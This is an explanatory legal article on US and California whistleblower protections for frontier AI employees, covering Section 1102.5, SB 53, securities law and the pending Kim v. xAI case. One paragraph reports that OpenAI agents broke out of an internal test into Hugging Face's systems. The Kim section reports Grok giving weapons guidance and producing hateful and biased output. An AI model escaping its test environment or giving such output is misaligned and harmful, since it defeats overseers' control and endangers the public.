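# Existing laws that employees of frontier AI companies can invoke when reporting risks

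## What makes a report about AI risk legally protected

A whistleblower is an insider, usually an employee, who reports wrongdoing or danger inside an organization to someone able to act on it. Whistleblower law, a branch of employment law, forbids retaliation (dismissal, demotion, threats or other punishment for a report) and lets people who suffer it claim money or their old job back. It does not ensure that anyone addresses the reported problem.

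Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their employees may discover that a model has a dangerous capability, meaning the ability to do something that could cause severe harm, such as help make a biological weapon or attack computer networks. Often nobody outside the company has the information to discover it. But most whistleblower laws in the United States protect employees only for reporting a breach of some law, and few laws limit what an AI model may be able to do. An employee who wants protection therefore usually has to connect the danger to a law written without AI in mind, such as one on securities, consumer protection, export control or privacy.

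### Dismissal at will and its exceptions

Private employment in the United States is "at will" by default, meaning that an employer can dismiss an employee at any time, for a bad reason or none, unless a contract or a legal rule forbids it. Warning about a safety risk does not by itself protect an employee from dismissal. Congress has never passed a general law against retaliation in the private sector. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) states that "there is no single federal whistleblower law."

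Congress has passed whistleblower protections industry by industry. The Institute for Law & AI's guide *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* (2025) gives railroads and food processing as examples, and *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) adds aviation, nuclear power, mining and environmental protection. AI has no such statute. The Occupational Safety and Health Act applies across industries, but it protects complaints about workplace safety, which would hardly include a report that a model helps strangers build weapons. In Bloomberg Tax's *AI Workers Seek Whistleblower Cover to Expose Emerging Threats* (2024), Hannah Bloch-Wehba, a law professor at Texas A&M University, explained that the gap exists because whistleblower protections are found only within laws regulating other subjects, and the country has no general law regulating technology.

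One federal criminal provision also applies across industries. It makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to retaliate against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offense. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that this covers little whistleblowing, since it excludes reports to Congress, for example. Only a prosecutor can bring the charge, so the provision is of limited use to someone who has just lost a job.

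State law fills some of the gaps in federal protection. The most important state statute for AI is Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, because most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California and the section protects reports of a breach of any federal, state or local law. Judges have also created a rule that lets employees sue over a dismissal that violates a clearly established public policy, and Wilson and colleagues count 44 states with some version of it. Gantt, a Harvard law student writing on the labor-law blog OnLabor, thinks an employee fired for disclosing a serious AI risk might win such a case, but it would be unwise to count on winning. According to Wilson and colleagues, courts have required the employee to identify a specific statutory violation, so the rule may not help when a serious risk breaks no specific law. LawAI warns that even a lawyer will often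 struggle to predict the outcome.

### Underlying law and protecting law

A protected report usually depends on two laws: an underlying law, which the reporter alleges the company broke, and a protecting law, which forbids the company to punish the reporter. An underlying law often does not come with protection, though it is easy to assume that it does.

Securities law forbids companies to deceive investors, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 forbid retaliation against people who report such deception. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and an employee can send evidence of one to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency. But the act doesn't prohibit firing that employee for doing so. In California, Section 1102.5 can protect employees who report violations of the FTC Act, an export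 rule or a criminal statute. In a state without a comparable law, an employee who correctly reports deception to the FTC could be fired and have no legal remedy.

The need for an underlying law also affects how whistleblowers frame their concerns. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, was worried about hate speech, misinformation and the effect of the company's products on children. According to Bloomberg Tax, Haugen used the whistleblower protections available through the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, and therefore claimed that Facebook had misled investors. It can be harder for an AI employee to frame a concern this way. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that a potential whistleblower does not want to guess whether a worry is "enough of a financial issue" for the SEC's rules to apply.

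Some whistleblower laws protect reports of danger even when nobody has broken a law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers civil servants who reasonably believe that they are disclosing a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Railroad workers have similar protection when they report hazardous conditions. State laws usually focus on illegal conduct. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the only exception, but LawAI describes an Illinois statute that also protects reports of danger and covers all employees in the state. Courts have decades of experience with this kind of protection. However, these laws do not cover many of the people who build frontier models, most of whom work for private companies in California.

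### Five questions to ask of a protecting law

No protecting law covers reporting as such. A report becomes a protected disclosure only if it meets the conditions of a particular statute, and those conditions, with the consequences, come down to five questions:

1. Who does the law cover?
2. What subject must the report concern?
3. What must the reporter believe?
4. Who may receive the report?
5. What remedy follows if the employer retaliates?

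Many whistleblower claims have failed because the law did not cover the person making them. After Sarbanes-Oxley took effect, the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary rather than the listed company. Congress amended the act in 2010 to include subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court read it to include the employees of contractors. Gitau and colleagues expect a similar problem in AI. There, the people at risk of being left out are outside evaluators, who test a model before release under an agreement between their own organization and the developer. These evaluators may see that a company has reported its test results selectively, but they are neither its employees nor its contractors.

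To be protected, a report usually has to be about a breach of law, and a company that breaks its own promises may not be breaking the law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, gives the example of a company that releases a model without following the protocol in its published safety policy. That is plainly risky, but it might not have been illegal when the study was written. California has since turned some of those promises into legal duties for the largest developers.

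The common standard is reasonable belief, which protects employees who are wrong about a violation if their belief was reasonable given the facts known at the time. Illinois uses good faith instead. Because much of the law in this field is unsettled, it matters that employees don't have to win the legal argument to keep their jobs. But under statutes like California's, the employee must reasonably believe that the company broke a law, and a well-founded belief that many people could die does not meet that requirement.

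Wilson and colleagues distinguish three levels of recipient: the employer, a government body, and the public, including the press. Section 1102.5 covers internal reports and reports to government. Going to a journalist is much riskier legally, and trade-secret law adds to the risk. Since 2016, a federal statute has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who reports something dangerous but lawful may therefore have no protection against dismissal or a lawsuit for revealing trade secrets.

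Remedies for retaliation mostly arrive late. The employee typically sues or files a complaint with an agency, and can recover lost pay or the job. The agency's investigation took nearly four years in the case of John Barnett, who reported safety problems at the aircraft maker Boeing, according to Wilson and colleagues. Some laws also award the employee a share of the money that the government recovers from the company. An employee can receive this award without having suffered retaliation, and some laws may provide a right to reinstatement but no award, so it is worth checking for each separately.

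### The "right to warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former AI employees made the gap in the subject requirement a public issue by signing an open letter. By TIME's count, eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six of the thirteen signed anonymously. The letter came weeks after news that OpenAI had made departing employees promise never to criticize the company or lose their vested equity.

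*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) argues that ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks it discusses are still unregulated. According to the paper, AI companies hold a great deal of nonpublic information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. They have only weak obligations to share this information with governments, and they have financial reasons to avoid oversight. As long as that remains true, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking.

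The signatories addressed their demands to the companies rather than to legislators. They wanted companies to end agreements that forbid criticism about risk, provide an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and build a culture that tolerates open criticism. They also wanted companies to promise not to punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. That last demand goes well beyond what most statutes protect. But a company's promise is not a law, so an employee who relies on it has at best a contract claim.

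The letter's legal diagnosis is broadly right, though a little too blunt. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) describe dangerous conduct at an AI company as legally uncertain rather than clearly legal. American criminal law contains some very broad offenses, and after a disaster an enterprising prosecutor might win a conviction under one of them. They compare the situation to that of Napster, the music-sharing service that started in 1999. It was unclear at first whether Napster's practices were legal, and the courts were still settling the status of its successors in 2005. An employee deciding whether to report a test result cannot wait that long. The reasonable-belief standard turns some of this uncertainty to the employee's advantage, which the letter does not consider. Even so, Bullock and Arnold doubt that an employee in the position they describe would have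 any recourse after being fired.

Legislators have since written two measures specific to AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects reports of danger even where the company broke no law. But the danger must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one of a few listed ways. Gantt notes that the act covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traced the narrow eligibility to late amendments. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), still a bill, would cover all employees and contractors and any "substantial and specific danger" that the employer failed to address appropriately. It had not left committee by June 2026, when its sponsors offered nearly the same text as an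 amendment to the annual defense bill. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, reported in October that the defense bill had passed the House and a Senate committee. There is no sign that the whistleblower text had become law by early December.

### Four test cases

Everyone else, and anyone reporting a danger below SB 53's threshold, must rely on the general laws. How well those laws fit varies with small changes in the facts, as four hypothetical cases show. In each case, a current employee in California has seen the internal evidence and reports it confidentially to a government agency. The cases differ only in the subject of the report.

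In a hypothetical by LawAI, internal tests show that a new model gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases it anyway, with safeguards that its own staff can get around, and says nothing false about it. LawAI concludes that California's general statute would not apply unless the release broke some law or regulation. Securities law is also of little help. Wilson and colleagues observe that if a company makes no public safety commitments, its employees have no misrepresentation to report. Employees therefore have less protection when their company says less about safety, which is a perverse result.

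**False assurance.** The company releases the same model after the same tests, with the same danger to the public as in the silent release, but it tells the public and its investors that testing found no serious risk. Bullock and Arnold built a similar case around cyberattacks, in which a company under pressure to match its competitors misstates its test results, and they called it highly uncertain whether the company's conduct was illegal. Including investors in the audience strengthens the employee's position, because the statement can be compared with the evidence and there is a body of law about such statements. Much then depends on whether the statement was material, meaning important enough that a reasonable investor or consumer would take it into account.

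An employee might find that weak security would let an outsider or a disloyal colleague easily copy the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, though no theft is known to have happened. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The federal bill specifically covers such a lapse, one that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. Under the general laws, bad practice alone is not a breach, so the employee must first find a rule that required the company to guard the weights, or a promise that it would.

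In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own with software tools, broke out of an internal test and into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A person who did this deliberately would be committing a crime. But many offenses require intent, and perhaps no one at the company intended the break-in, which weakens an employee's claim to be reporting a crime. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who saw the risk and warned the government before the break-in, when a warning could still have prevented it. They find it unclear whether current law would have protected that employee.

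## California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code fills much of the gap that federal law leaves. LawAI calls it the most important whistleblower protection that employees of frontier AI companies now have. Most people who build frontier models work in California, and LawAI considers the statute quite strong. It applies in every industry and covers reported violations of any state or federal statute or any local, state or federal regulation. It can therefore protect employees who report violations of laws that have no whistleblower protections of their own.

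The breadth of Section 1102.5 also affects which new laws would be worth passing. In March 2025, experts asked by California's governor to report on frontier AI published a draft that did not mention the section. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, pointed out the omission and added that a new law protecting AI employees who report illegal conduct would probably be redundant in California unless it also covered dangers that don't involve illegal conduct.

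### The text of the statute

California's legislature enacted section 1102.5 in 1984, and Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5* dates the latest amendment to January 2024. The central rule, in subdivision (b) of the text FindLaw publishes, is that an employer may not retaliate against an employee for disclosing information if the employee has "reasonable cause to believe" that it discloses a violation of a statute or regulation. The rule does not cover violations of foreign law, so an employee who reports that a company evaded the European Union's AI rules would need reasonable cause to believe that the same conduct also broke an American law. It covers violations of a company's own safety policy only if a law requires the company to follow that policy.

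The employee may report to a public agency (including the police), a superior, or a colleague who has the power to investigate or correct the violation, so there is no need to contact the government. Managers, in-house lawyers and compliance officers usually qualify as recipients. Journalists do not qualify, and friends on other teams usually don't either.

The law protects employees "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties". This matters at an AI company because the people most likely to find a dangerous capability are those hired to look for it. Without this clause, the company could argue that an evaluator who reported an alarming test result was only doing their job and was not whistleblowing.

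The section also forbids an employer from retaliating against someone who has not reported anything, if the employer believes that the person did or may do so. CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a workplace notice on the state university's site, calls such people perceived whistleblowers. The section also protects a whistleblower's family members and employees who exercised these rights in an earlier job. If an engineer reports one AI company and then joins another, the second company may not retaliate for the earlier report.

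Employees may also refuse to take part in illegal activity, but the standard is stricter than for reporting it. Subdivision (c) protects a refusal to join an activity that "would result in a violation" and doesn't mention reasonable cause to believe. In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), a California appeals court interpreted this omission to mean that the employee must show the activity would actually have broken the law. An engineer who refuses to help release a model therefore takes a greater legal risk than one who reports the release, at least where the law is unclear.

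Subdivision (a) forbids employers to adopt or enforce any policy that prevents employees from making these reports. A rule that staff may never discuss test results with a government agency would be hard to defend under it. But subdivision (g) exempts policies that protect the confidentiality of trade secrets, as well as action against employees who violate that confidentiality. A company might invoke this exception against almost any detailed report about an unreleased model. The employee could answer that a confidential report to an official does not violate confidentiality, since federal law grants immunity for it when its sole purpose is to report a suspected violation of law. That is a good argument, although the federal immunity covers liability for disclosing the secret and does not itself forbid a dismissal. An employee who reports only the necessary facts leaves less room for this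 dispute.

If the employer retaliates anyway, the employee can sue for damages. The employee also receives a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, and the court may order the employer to pay the employee's legal fees. The penalty is small for this industry, where lost shares may be worth far more than lost salary. California does not give the employee a share of what the government recovers from the company.

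### Proving that the report led to the dismissal

Employers accused of retaliation usually give another reason for the dismissal, such as poor performance or a reorganization, and sometimes that reason is partly true. Section 1102.6 therefore divides the burden of proof. The employee must first show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing" evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee for legitimate, independent reasons even without the report.

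For almost two decades, many courts used a different test anyway, one the U.S. Supreme Court had developed for discrimination cases. Under that test, once the employer offered a legitimate reason, the employee had to prove it was a pretext. The choice of test decided the first ruling in a lawsuit by Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for the manufacturer PPG. Lawson said a supervisor had ordered him to tint slow-selling paint in colors customers had not asked for, so that the retailer would have to discount it and PPG would not have to buy it back. He complained to the company's ethics hotline and refused to take part. PPG stopped the practice but let the supervisor keep evaluating him, and some months later it fired him for poor performance. Lawson had often missed sales targets. The trial court found too little evidence of pretext and ruled for the company.

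Justice Kruger wrote for the California Supreme Court in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022) that Section 1102.6, rather than the older test, governs whistleblower retaliation claims. An employee can meet the first burden even if the employer's stated reason was genuine, as long as retaliation also contributed. PPG wanted to keep the older test for summary judgment, the stage at which a judge decides whether a case needs a trial. The court refused because employees would then have to show before trial that retaliation was in effect the only reason, when at trial they need only show that it was one of several.

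The employee still has to prove a retaliatory motive, and an employer with strong evidence of an independent reason for its action can still win, even before trial. An employee who copies thousands of confidential files before making a report may give the company such a reason. But *Lawson* substantially helps staff at companies that reorganize every few months, since those companies can nearly always point to a canceled project as the reason for a dismissal.

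A related provision, Section 98.6, covers the same reports. Since January 2024, it has presumed retaliation when an employer acts against the employee within 90 days of the report, though the employer can rebut the presumption.

In 2023, the state Supreme Court removed another common defense, the argument that an employee who reports a violation the recipient already knows about has not disclosed anything. Justice Liu wrote in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc* that such a report, whether to an employer or an agency, is still a protected disclosure. According to Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Holds That Whistleblower Statute Protects Employees* (2023), a bartender at a nightclub in Orange County had complained to the owner about not being paid for three shifts. The owner, who presumably already knew about the unpaid wages, fired the bartender and threatened to contact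 the immigration authorities.

The *Kolla's* decision is especially relevant to AI companies because test results circulate among researchers and managers before a release, and a manager who receives a warning has often read the same results. Before *Kolla's*, the company could have argued that the warning was not protected because the manager already knew the information. The ruling also helps an employee who reports to an agency that has already tested the model.

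### How exactly the employee must identify the law

An employee does not have to cite a statute when making the report. In *Ross v. County of Riverside* (2019), a prosecutor had told superiors that the evidence in a murder case was too weak to continue. The county argued that the prosecutor had never said the county was breaking a particular law, but the appeals court found that this was not required. In a lawsuit, however, the employee must point to a statute or regulation that the reported conduct may have violated.

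California's standard jury instructions make the same distinction. Under Instruction 4603, which courts use for Section 1102.5, jurors decide whether the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the information disclosed a violation. An optional passage states that the law does not protect the disclosure of policies that an employee considers merely unwise, wasteful, or gross misconduct. A company would surely ask for that passage in a case about a model released too early.

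A sensible safety concern can fall outside the law's protection, as *Carter v. Escondido Union High School District* (2007) shows. A teacher reported that a football coach had recommended a weight-gain supplement to a student. The teacher later lost the job and won a jury verdict, but the appeals court overturned the verdict because the recommendation, however unwise, had not violated a law that could support the claim. An employee who reported only that a model is too dangerous to release would face the same objection.

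So it is prudent for employees to mention the law early, even though the statute does not require it. An employee who writes "I think this may be unlawful because we told customers the opposite" creates evidence that they held that belief at the time. The message also makes it harder for managers to say later that they took it for an ordinary disagreement about research priorities.

It is less clear whether the law protects reports of a breach that has not happened yet. Subdivision (b) protects information that "discloses a violation", in the present tense, while the clause on refusals covers an activity that "would result in" one. A company could argue that the legislature chose to cover future breaches only for refusals. An employee could reply that the legislature wanted early reports. Kruger quotes a 2003 committee analysis according to which that year's amendments were meant to "encourage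 earlier and more frequent reporting of wrongdoing". Making an employee wait until someone had used a model to commit a crime would fit poorly with that purpose. Neither *Lawson* nor *Kolla's* settles the question, because the reported misconduct in both cases had already begun.

An employee can often avoid the problem by identifying a breach that is already complete, such as skipping a test that a regulation requires or making a false statement to a customer. An agreement to commit a crime can itself be a crime before anyone carries it out. A general prediction that an unsafe model will cause illegal harm is a much weaker basis for a claim, and a case now pending in California depends partly on such a prediction.

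### Kim v. X.AI

Devin Kim joined Elon Musk's company xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees, and led a team there from December. On June 9, 2026, Kim sued xAI and its new owner, SpaceX, in the Superior Court for Santa Clara County. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), by Kim's lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, alleges that neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). News coverage up to early December 2026 shows no answer from the defendants and no ruling, so the facts below are Kim's account.

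Kim began complaining in December 2024 that xAI gave too few resources to safety. In January 2025, Kim warned that the company's chatbot, Grok, could give usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons. In July, Kim proposed strengthening tests and training the model to refuse such requests. Kim also studied whether Grok treated racial groups differently. That July, Grok praised Hitler in public posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Kim then moved to the safety team full-time, and in August sent the legal department a report on discrimination in the model.

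On Friday, September 12, Kim briefed Musk on the project. The following Monday, Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI and Kim's supervisor, fired Kim, saying that the safety project was "not working out". Kim and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, had planned to demonstrate their findings that week. Hendrycks objected to the dismissal and, by Kim's account, later said that Ba had repeatedly changed the reason for it.

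If Kim can prove this sequence, the evidence of causation is strong. The dismissal came three days after the briefing, well within the 90-day period in Section 98.6, the basis of a separate claim by Kim. Shifting explanations are classic evidence of a retaliatory motive. Kim also alleges that xAI wanted to stop some shares from vesting. Under the older test, this second motive might have complicated the case, but after *Lawson* it does not defeat the claim.

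The recipients also look adequate. Kim made every report inside the company, which Section 1102.5 allows. Ba and Musk had authority over Kim, and the head of the legal department presumably had authority to investigate. The fellow safety team member Kim also lists is a less certain recipient, as is Hendrycks if the adviser was not an employee, but the claim does not need either of them. Under *Kolla's*, the reports can be protected even if the managers already knew how Grok behaved.

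The underlying law is the weaker part of the case. Kim's lawyers name several statutes, and each has a different difficulty.

| Law named | What Kim connects to it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Federal criminal law on weapons instructions, 18 U.S.C. § 842(p)(2)(B) | Grok could explain how to make bombs or biological weapons | The offense requires knowledge of the recipient's violent purpose, and the harm was still a prediction |
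| California Government Code § 11549.63 | Grok treated racial groups differently, and safeguards were inadequate | The quoted passage sets out what "should" happen and imposes no evident duty on a private company |
| California's consumer-protection and unfair-competition statutes | xAI presented Grok to consumers as safe and unbiased | Kim describes complaints about the model, with little about complaints concerning xAI's statements |

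Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight try to address the first difficulty by alleging that xAI "knew or had reason to know" that some users intended violence. The criminal statute requires more than "reason to know," but Kim does not have to prove that xAI committed the crime. A jury would decide whether an engineer in Kim's position, who would not be an expert on the mental element of weapons offenses, could reasonably have believed that it had. Whether Kim believed at the time that xAI had already broken the law, or only that it eventually would, is a harder question. The complaint contains language supporting each reading, and much of it is about what Grok "could" do.

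The consumer-protection theory seems the most promising, because statements about Grok's safety and fairness were already public when Kim complained. It would be stronger if Kim's August report to the legal department compared its findings with those statements, but the lawyers do not say whether it did.

Kim alleges that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid testing that European law required. That would be a concrete breach, but Section 1102.5 does not cover European law, and Kim does not claim to have reported the alleged breach. The allegation therefore probably helps Kim less than it seems to, though it may still be useful as evidence of Ba's attitude to safety rules.

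### Dismissal in violation of public policy

Kim's third claim rests on the judge-made rule against dismissals that violate public policy. The leading California case is *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), in which an employee alleged that his company fired him for refusing to help fix gasoline prices. An employee who brings this kind of claim can seek damages for emotional distress and, if the employer acted maliciously, punitive damages.

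The California Supreme Court summarized the conditions that the policy must meet in *Stevenson v. Superior Court* (1997). A constitutional or statutory provision must express the policy, and the policy must benefit the public at large, be well established at the time of the dismissal, and be substantial and fundamental. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), the court applied these conditions to an inspector who had objected that the company was shipping defective aircraft parts. It accepted federal aviation safety regulations as a source of policy because a statute authorized them and they protected the public. The inspector needed only a reasonable suspicion of a violation, not proof.

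Lawyers disagree about how broadly this claim would apply to AI. Stephen Kohn, who represents whistleblowers, thinks it covers an employee with a valid concern about a catastrophe. The law professor Geoffrey Rapp is doubtful. LawAI says that whistleblowing often qualifies when it improves public safety, but that the result depends so much on the court and the facts that a statute is generally preferable.

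*Green* gives Kohn's view some support. A defective safeguard can endanger the public much as a defective aircraft part can, and the court cared about that danger. But the inspector could point to detailed federal rules on aircraft parts, and an AI employee usually has nothing comparable. A court that followed *Carter* would ask which law expresses the policy, and a general principle against causing catastrophes is not a statute. Under present law the doubters have the stronger argument, at least where a company has released a dangerous model without breaking any rule.

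Kim relies on the Government Code section in the table, which calls for "proactive guardrails" against bioterrorism, cyberattacks and discrimination. Such a declaration is a poor basis for claiming that xAI violated a law, but a better one for a public-policy claim, which requires a statute that expresses a policy but not necessarily one that the company broke. An employee could make a similar argument from SB 53. The company would reply that the legislature chose which employees SB 53 protects and that judges should not extend the list. If the court in *Kim* rules on the public-policy claim, its treatment of the Government Code section may be more useful to other AI employees than the rest of the decision.

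Kim also bases this claim on Section 1102.5, as employees commonly do. A claim on that basis may add remedies but covers no new subject matter, and it will probably succeed or fail with the statutory claim.

### Contractors and staff outside California

Section 1102.5 protects employees, so an independent contractor who loses a contract after reporting a legal violation will generally have no claim under it. However, the label in the contract does not determine whether a worker is an employee. California's Labor Code generally treats a worker as an employee unless the company shows that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade. Under that test, a person who rates a chatbot's answers all day under the company's instructions might well be an employee. The code has many exceptions for particular occupations, so a worker's status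 is often uncertain.

Workers who come through a staffing firm are in a better position because the section's definition of an employer includes a "client employer", broadly a company that obtains workers from a labor contractor for its ordinary business. These workers may therefore have a claim against the AI company as well as the staffing firm. The definition does not obviously cover an outside organization that evaluates models. If an AI company ends that organization's access after a critical report, the evaluators still have their jobs, and the company has retaliated against the organization rather than an employee.

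Where an employee works can matter as much as job status. California courts presume that a state statute does not apply to conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it to. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the state Supreme Court applied California's overtime rules to residents of other states while they were working in California, but it did not extend the state's unfair-competition law to their work in other states. Section 1102.5 therefore may not protect an engineer in Seattle or London whose employer has its headquarters in San Francisco. The engineer could argue that managers in California received the report and decided on the dismissal, but that position is much weaker than that of Kim, who lived and worked in the state.

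### Silent release and false assurance

The employee in the silent release meets every requirement of Section 1102.5 except that there is no violation to report. No general statute prohibits releasing a model to the public merely because it can help someone make a biological weapon, and the federal weapons offense would require proof of what the company knew about particular users.

A release that violates the company's own safety policy may also violate the law. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If the company promised in its framework not to release a model with these test results, the release probably violated SB 53, and Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports the violation, including engineers and salespeople whom SB 53's own whistleblower provision does not cover. If the framework is vague or lets executives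 approve exceptions, the employee would be left with a public-policy claim that a court might well reject.

In the false assurance example, the company has already made the statement about its tests, so the employee does not have to argue about future breaches. The statement may have violated securities law, consumer-protection law or SB 53, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The employee can report the facts without deciding which of these laws the company broke. Section 1102.5 covers reports to any government agency, so a report to the state attorney general has the same protection from retaliation as a report to the SEC.

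The company's best defense would be that its statement was an honest judgment. Researchers often disagree about whether a test shows a serious risk, and SB 53 makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An employee who merely interprets the results more pessimistically than management has a fairly weak case, but having an internal document that contradicts the public statement would give them reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, even if a court later decides that it did not.

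## False or misleading statements to investors

Securities law governs what a company tells investors but doesn't limit how dangerous its products may be, so a safety failure becomes securities fraud only when the company misleads investors about it. An employee who has found a dangerous capability therefore has to compare the internal evidence with the company's statements to investors, and may find no discrepancy.

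### Rule 10b-5

Most securities fraud cases rest on Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942. Paragraph (b) forbids untrue statements of a material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. It also forbids leaving out a material fact if the omission makes a statement misleading. The SEC must prove that the statement was materially false or misleading, that the speaker acted intentionally or recklessly, and that the statement was connected to a securities transaction. Investors who sue must also prove that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it. The SEC does not have to prove either, so it can act on an employee's information before the share price moves.

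A literally true statement can still mislead. Suppose a company announces that it tested a model for biological risks before release, but leaves out that the model gave dangerous answers throughout the tests. Investors would probably assume the model had done well.

The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the "total mix" of available information. For events that may never happen, courts follow *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) and consider both the probability and the size of the consequences. For example, a 5 percent chance of an accident that would halve a company's value is an expected loss of 2.5 percent of that value. Courts don't apply this as a formula, but the principle allows an unlikely catastrophe to be material. The evidence need not be conclusive either. In *Matrixx v.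 Siracusano* (2011), the maker of a cold remedy argued that the reports it had received of users losing their sense of smell were too few to be statistically significant. The Court unanimously refused to require statistical significance.

Whether a defect is material depends on what matters to an investor. Harm to other people counts because it could bring lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. The same defect may be material at a company that sells only AI models but immaterial at Alphabet or Microsoft, which have other large businesses.

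Intent is often the hardest element to prove, since the executive who made a false statement may not know it is false, even if a researcher does. An internal warning can help prove intent, because an executive who has read the test results and then repeats the statement can hardly claim an honest mistake. For sales of securities, the SEC can also use the parts of Section 17(a) of the Securities Act that require only negligence.

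The SEC charged Boeing with misleading investors, in what may be the closest precedent for an AI safety case. In November 2018, a month after a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, Boeing assured the public that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies." An internal review had already found a safety problem in the flight-control software, and Boeing was redesigning the software. In 2022, the company agreed to pay $200 million and its former chief executive $1 million, without admitting the SEC's findings. The SEC had to show only that Boeing had misled investors about what it knew, not that the plane was unsafe to fly.

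An employee who reports under Section 1102.5 does not have to prove intent, only a reasonable belief that the statement broke the law.

### Private companies and employees' shares

Rule 10b-5 covers "any security", whether or not it trades on an exchange, so it applies to frontier AI companies that raise money privately. In 2018, the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, with raising more than $700 million through false claims about its technology. The rule requires a false statement to be connected with the purchase or sale of a security. Investors in a listed company trade every day on what it publishes, but a private company's blog post may have little to do with any sale of its shares, so a slide from a presentation to investors is much better evidence.

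Employees can be the investors whom a company misleads. In 2011, the SEC sued Stiefel Laboratories, a family-controlled drug maker, for buying back employees' shares at low prices while hiding that outside investors had valued the company far higher. Protection is a little less certain for shares that employees receive as pay, because granting them may not count as a sale. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, treated a grant of stock options as a sale in *Falkowski v. Imation* (2002), a case about a related statute. Other courts have found no sale where employees received shares automatically and gave up nothing identifiable in return. An engineer who accepted a lower salary in exchange for shares, or who paid to exercise options, has a stronger argument that there was a sale.

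### Optimism, opinions, forecasts and silence

Courts ignore claims too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on, which lawyers call puffery. Hewlett-Packard investors sued because the company had promoted its high ethical standards while its chief executive was breaking them. The Ninth Circuit threw out the suit in 2017 because a code of ethics expresses aspirations. A court might well say the same of the claim reported in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Numbers can be specific enough to rely on. After an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010, a federal judge let investors sue Massey Energy over its safety claims, which included published injury rates.

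The law protects opinions more than statements of fact, but opinions can still be misleading. "We believe this model is safe to release" is misleading if the speaker doesn't believe it. Under *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), it can also be misleading if the speaker omits facts about the basis for the opinion that a reasonable investor would expect to hear, such as that the company skipped its usual tests. The Court added that investors do not expect every fact to support an opinion. A company need not reveal that one junior lawyer had doubts when six senior colleagues approved, and presumably it need not reveal the doubts of one junior safety researcher in the same situation.

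A 1995 statute protects forecasts by listed companies if they come with meaningful warnings, or if investors cannot prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. For example, it can protect the statement "We will add stronger security next year" but not "We have added stronger security." The protection does not apply to initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public, or to cases brought by the SEC. Judges have developed a similar doctrine that does apply to IPOs, but it too covers only statements about the future.

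Finally, a company can avoid liability by saying nothing. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a company that stored heavy, high-sulfur fuel oil, and a United Nations agency had adopted a rule that would sharply limit sulfur in ship fuel. Macquarie did not discuss the rule with investors. When it announced a fall in storage business in 2018, its shares dropped about 41 percent. Moab Partners, an investor, argued that SEC regulations had required Macquarie to disclose the threat and that its silence was therefore fraud.

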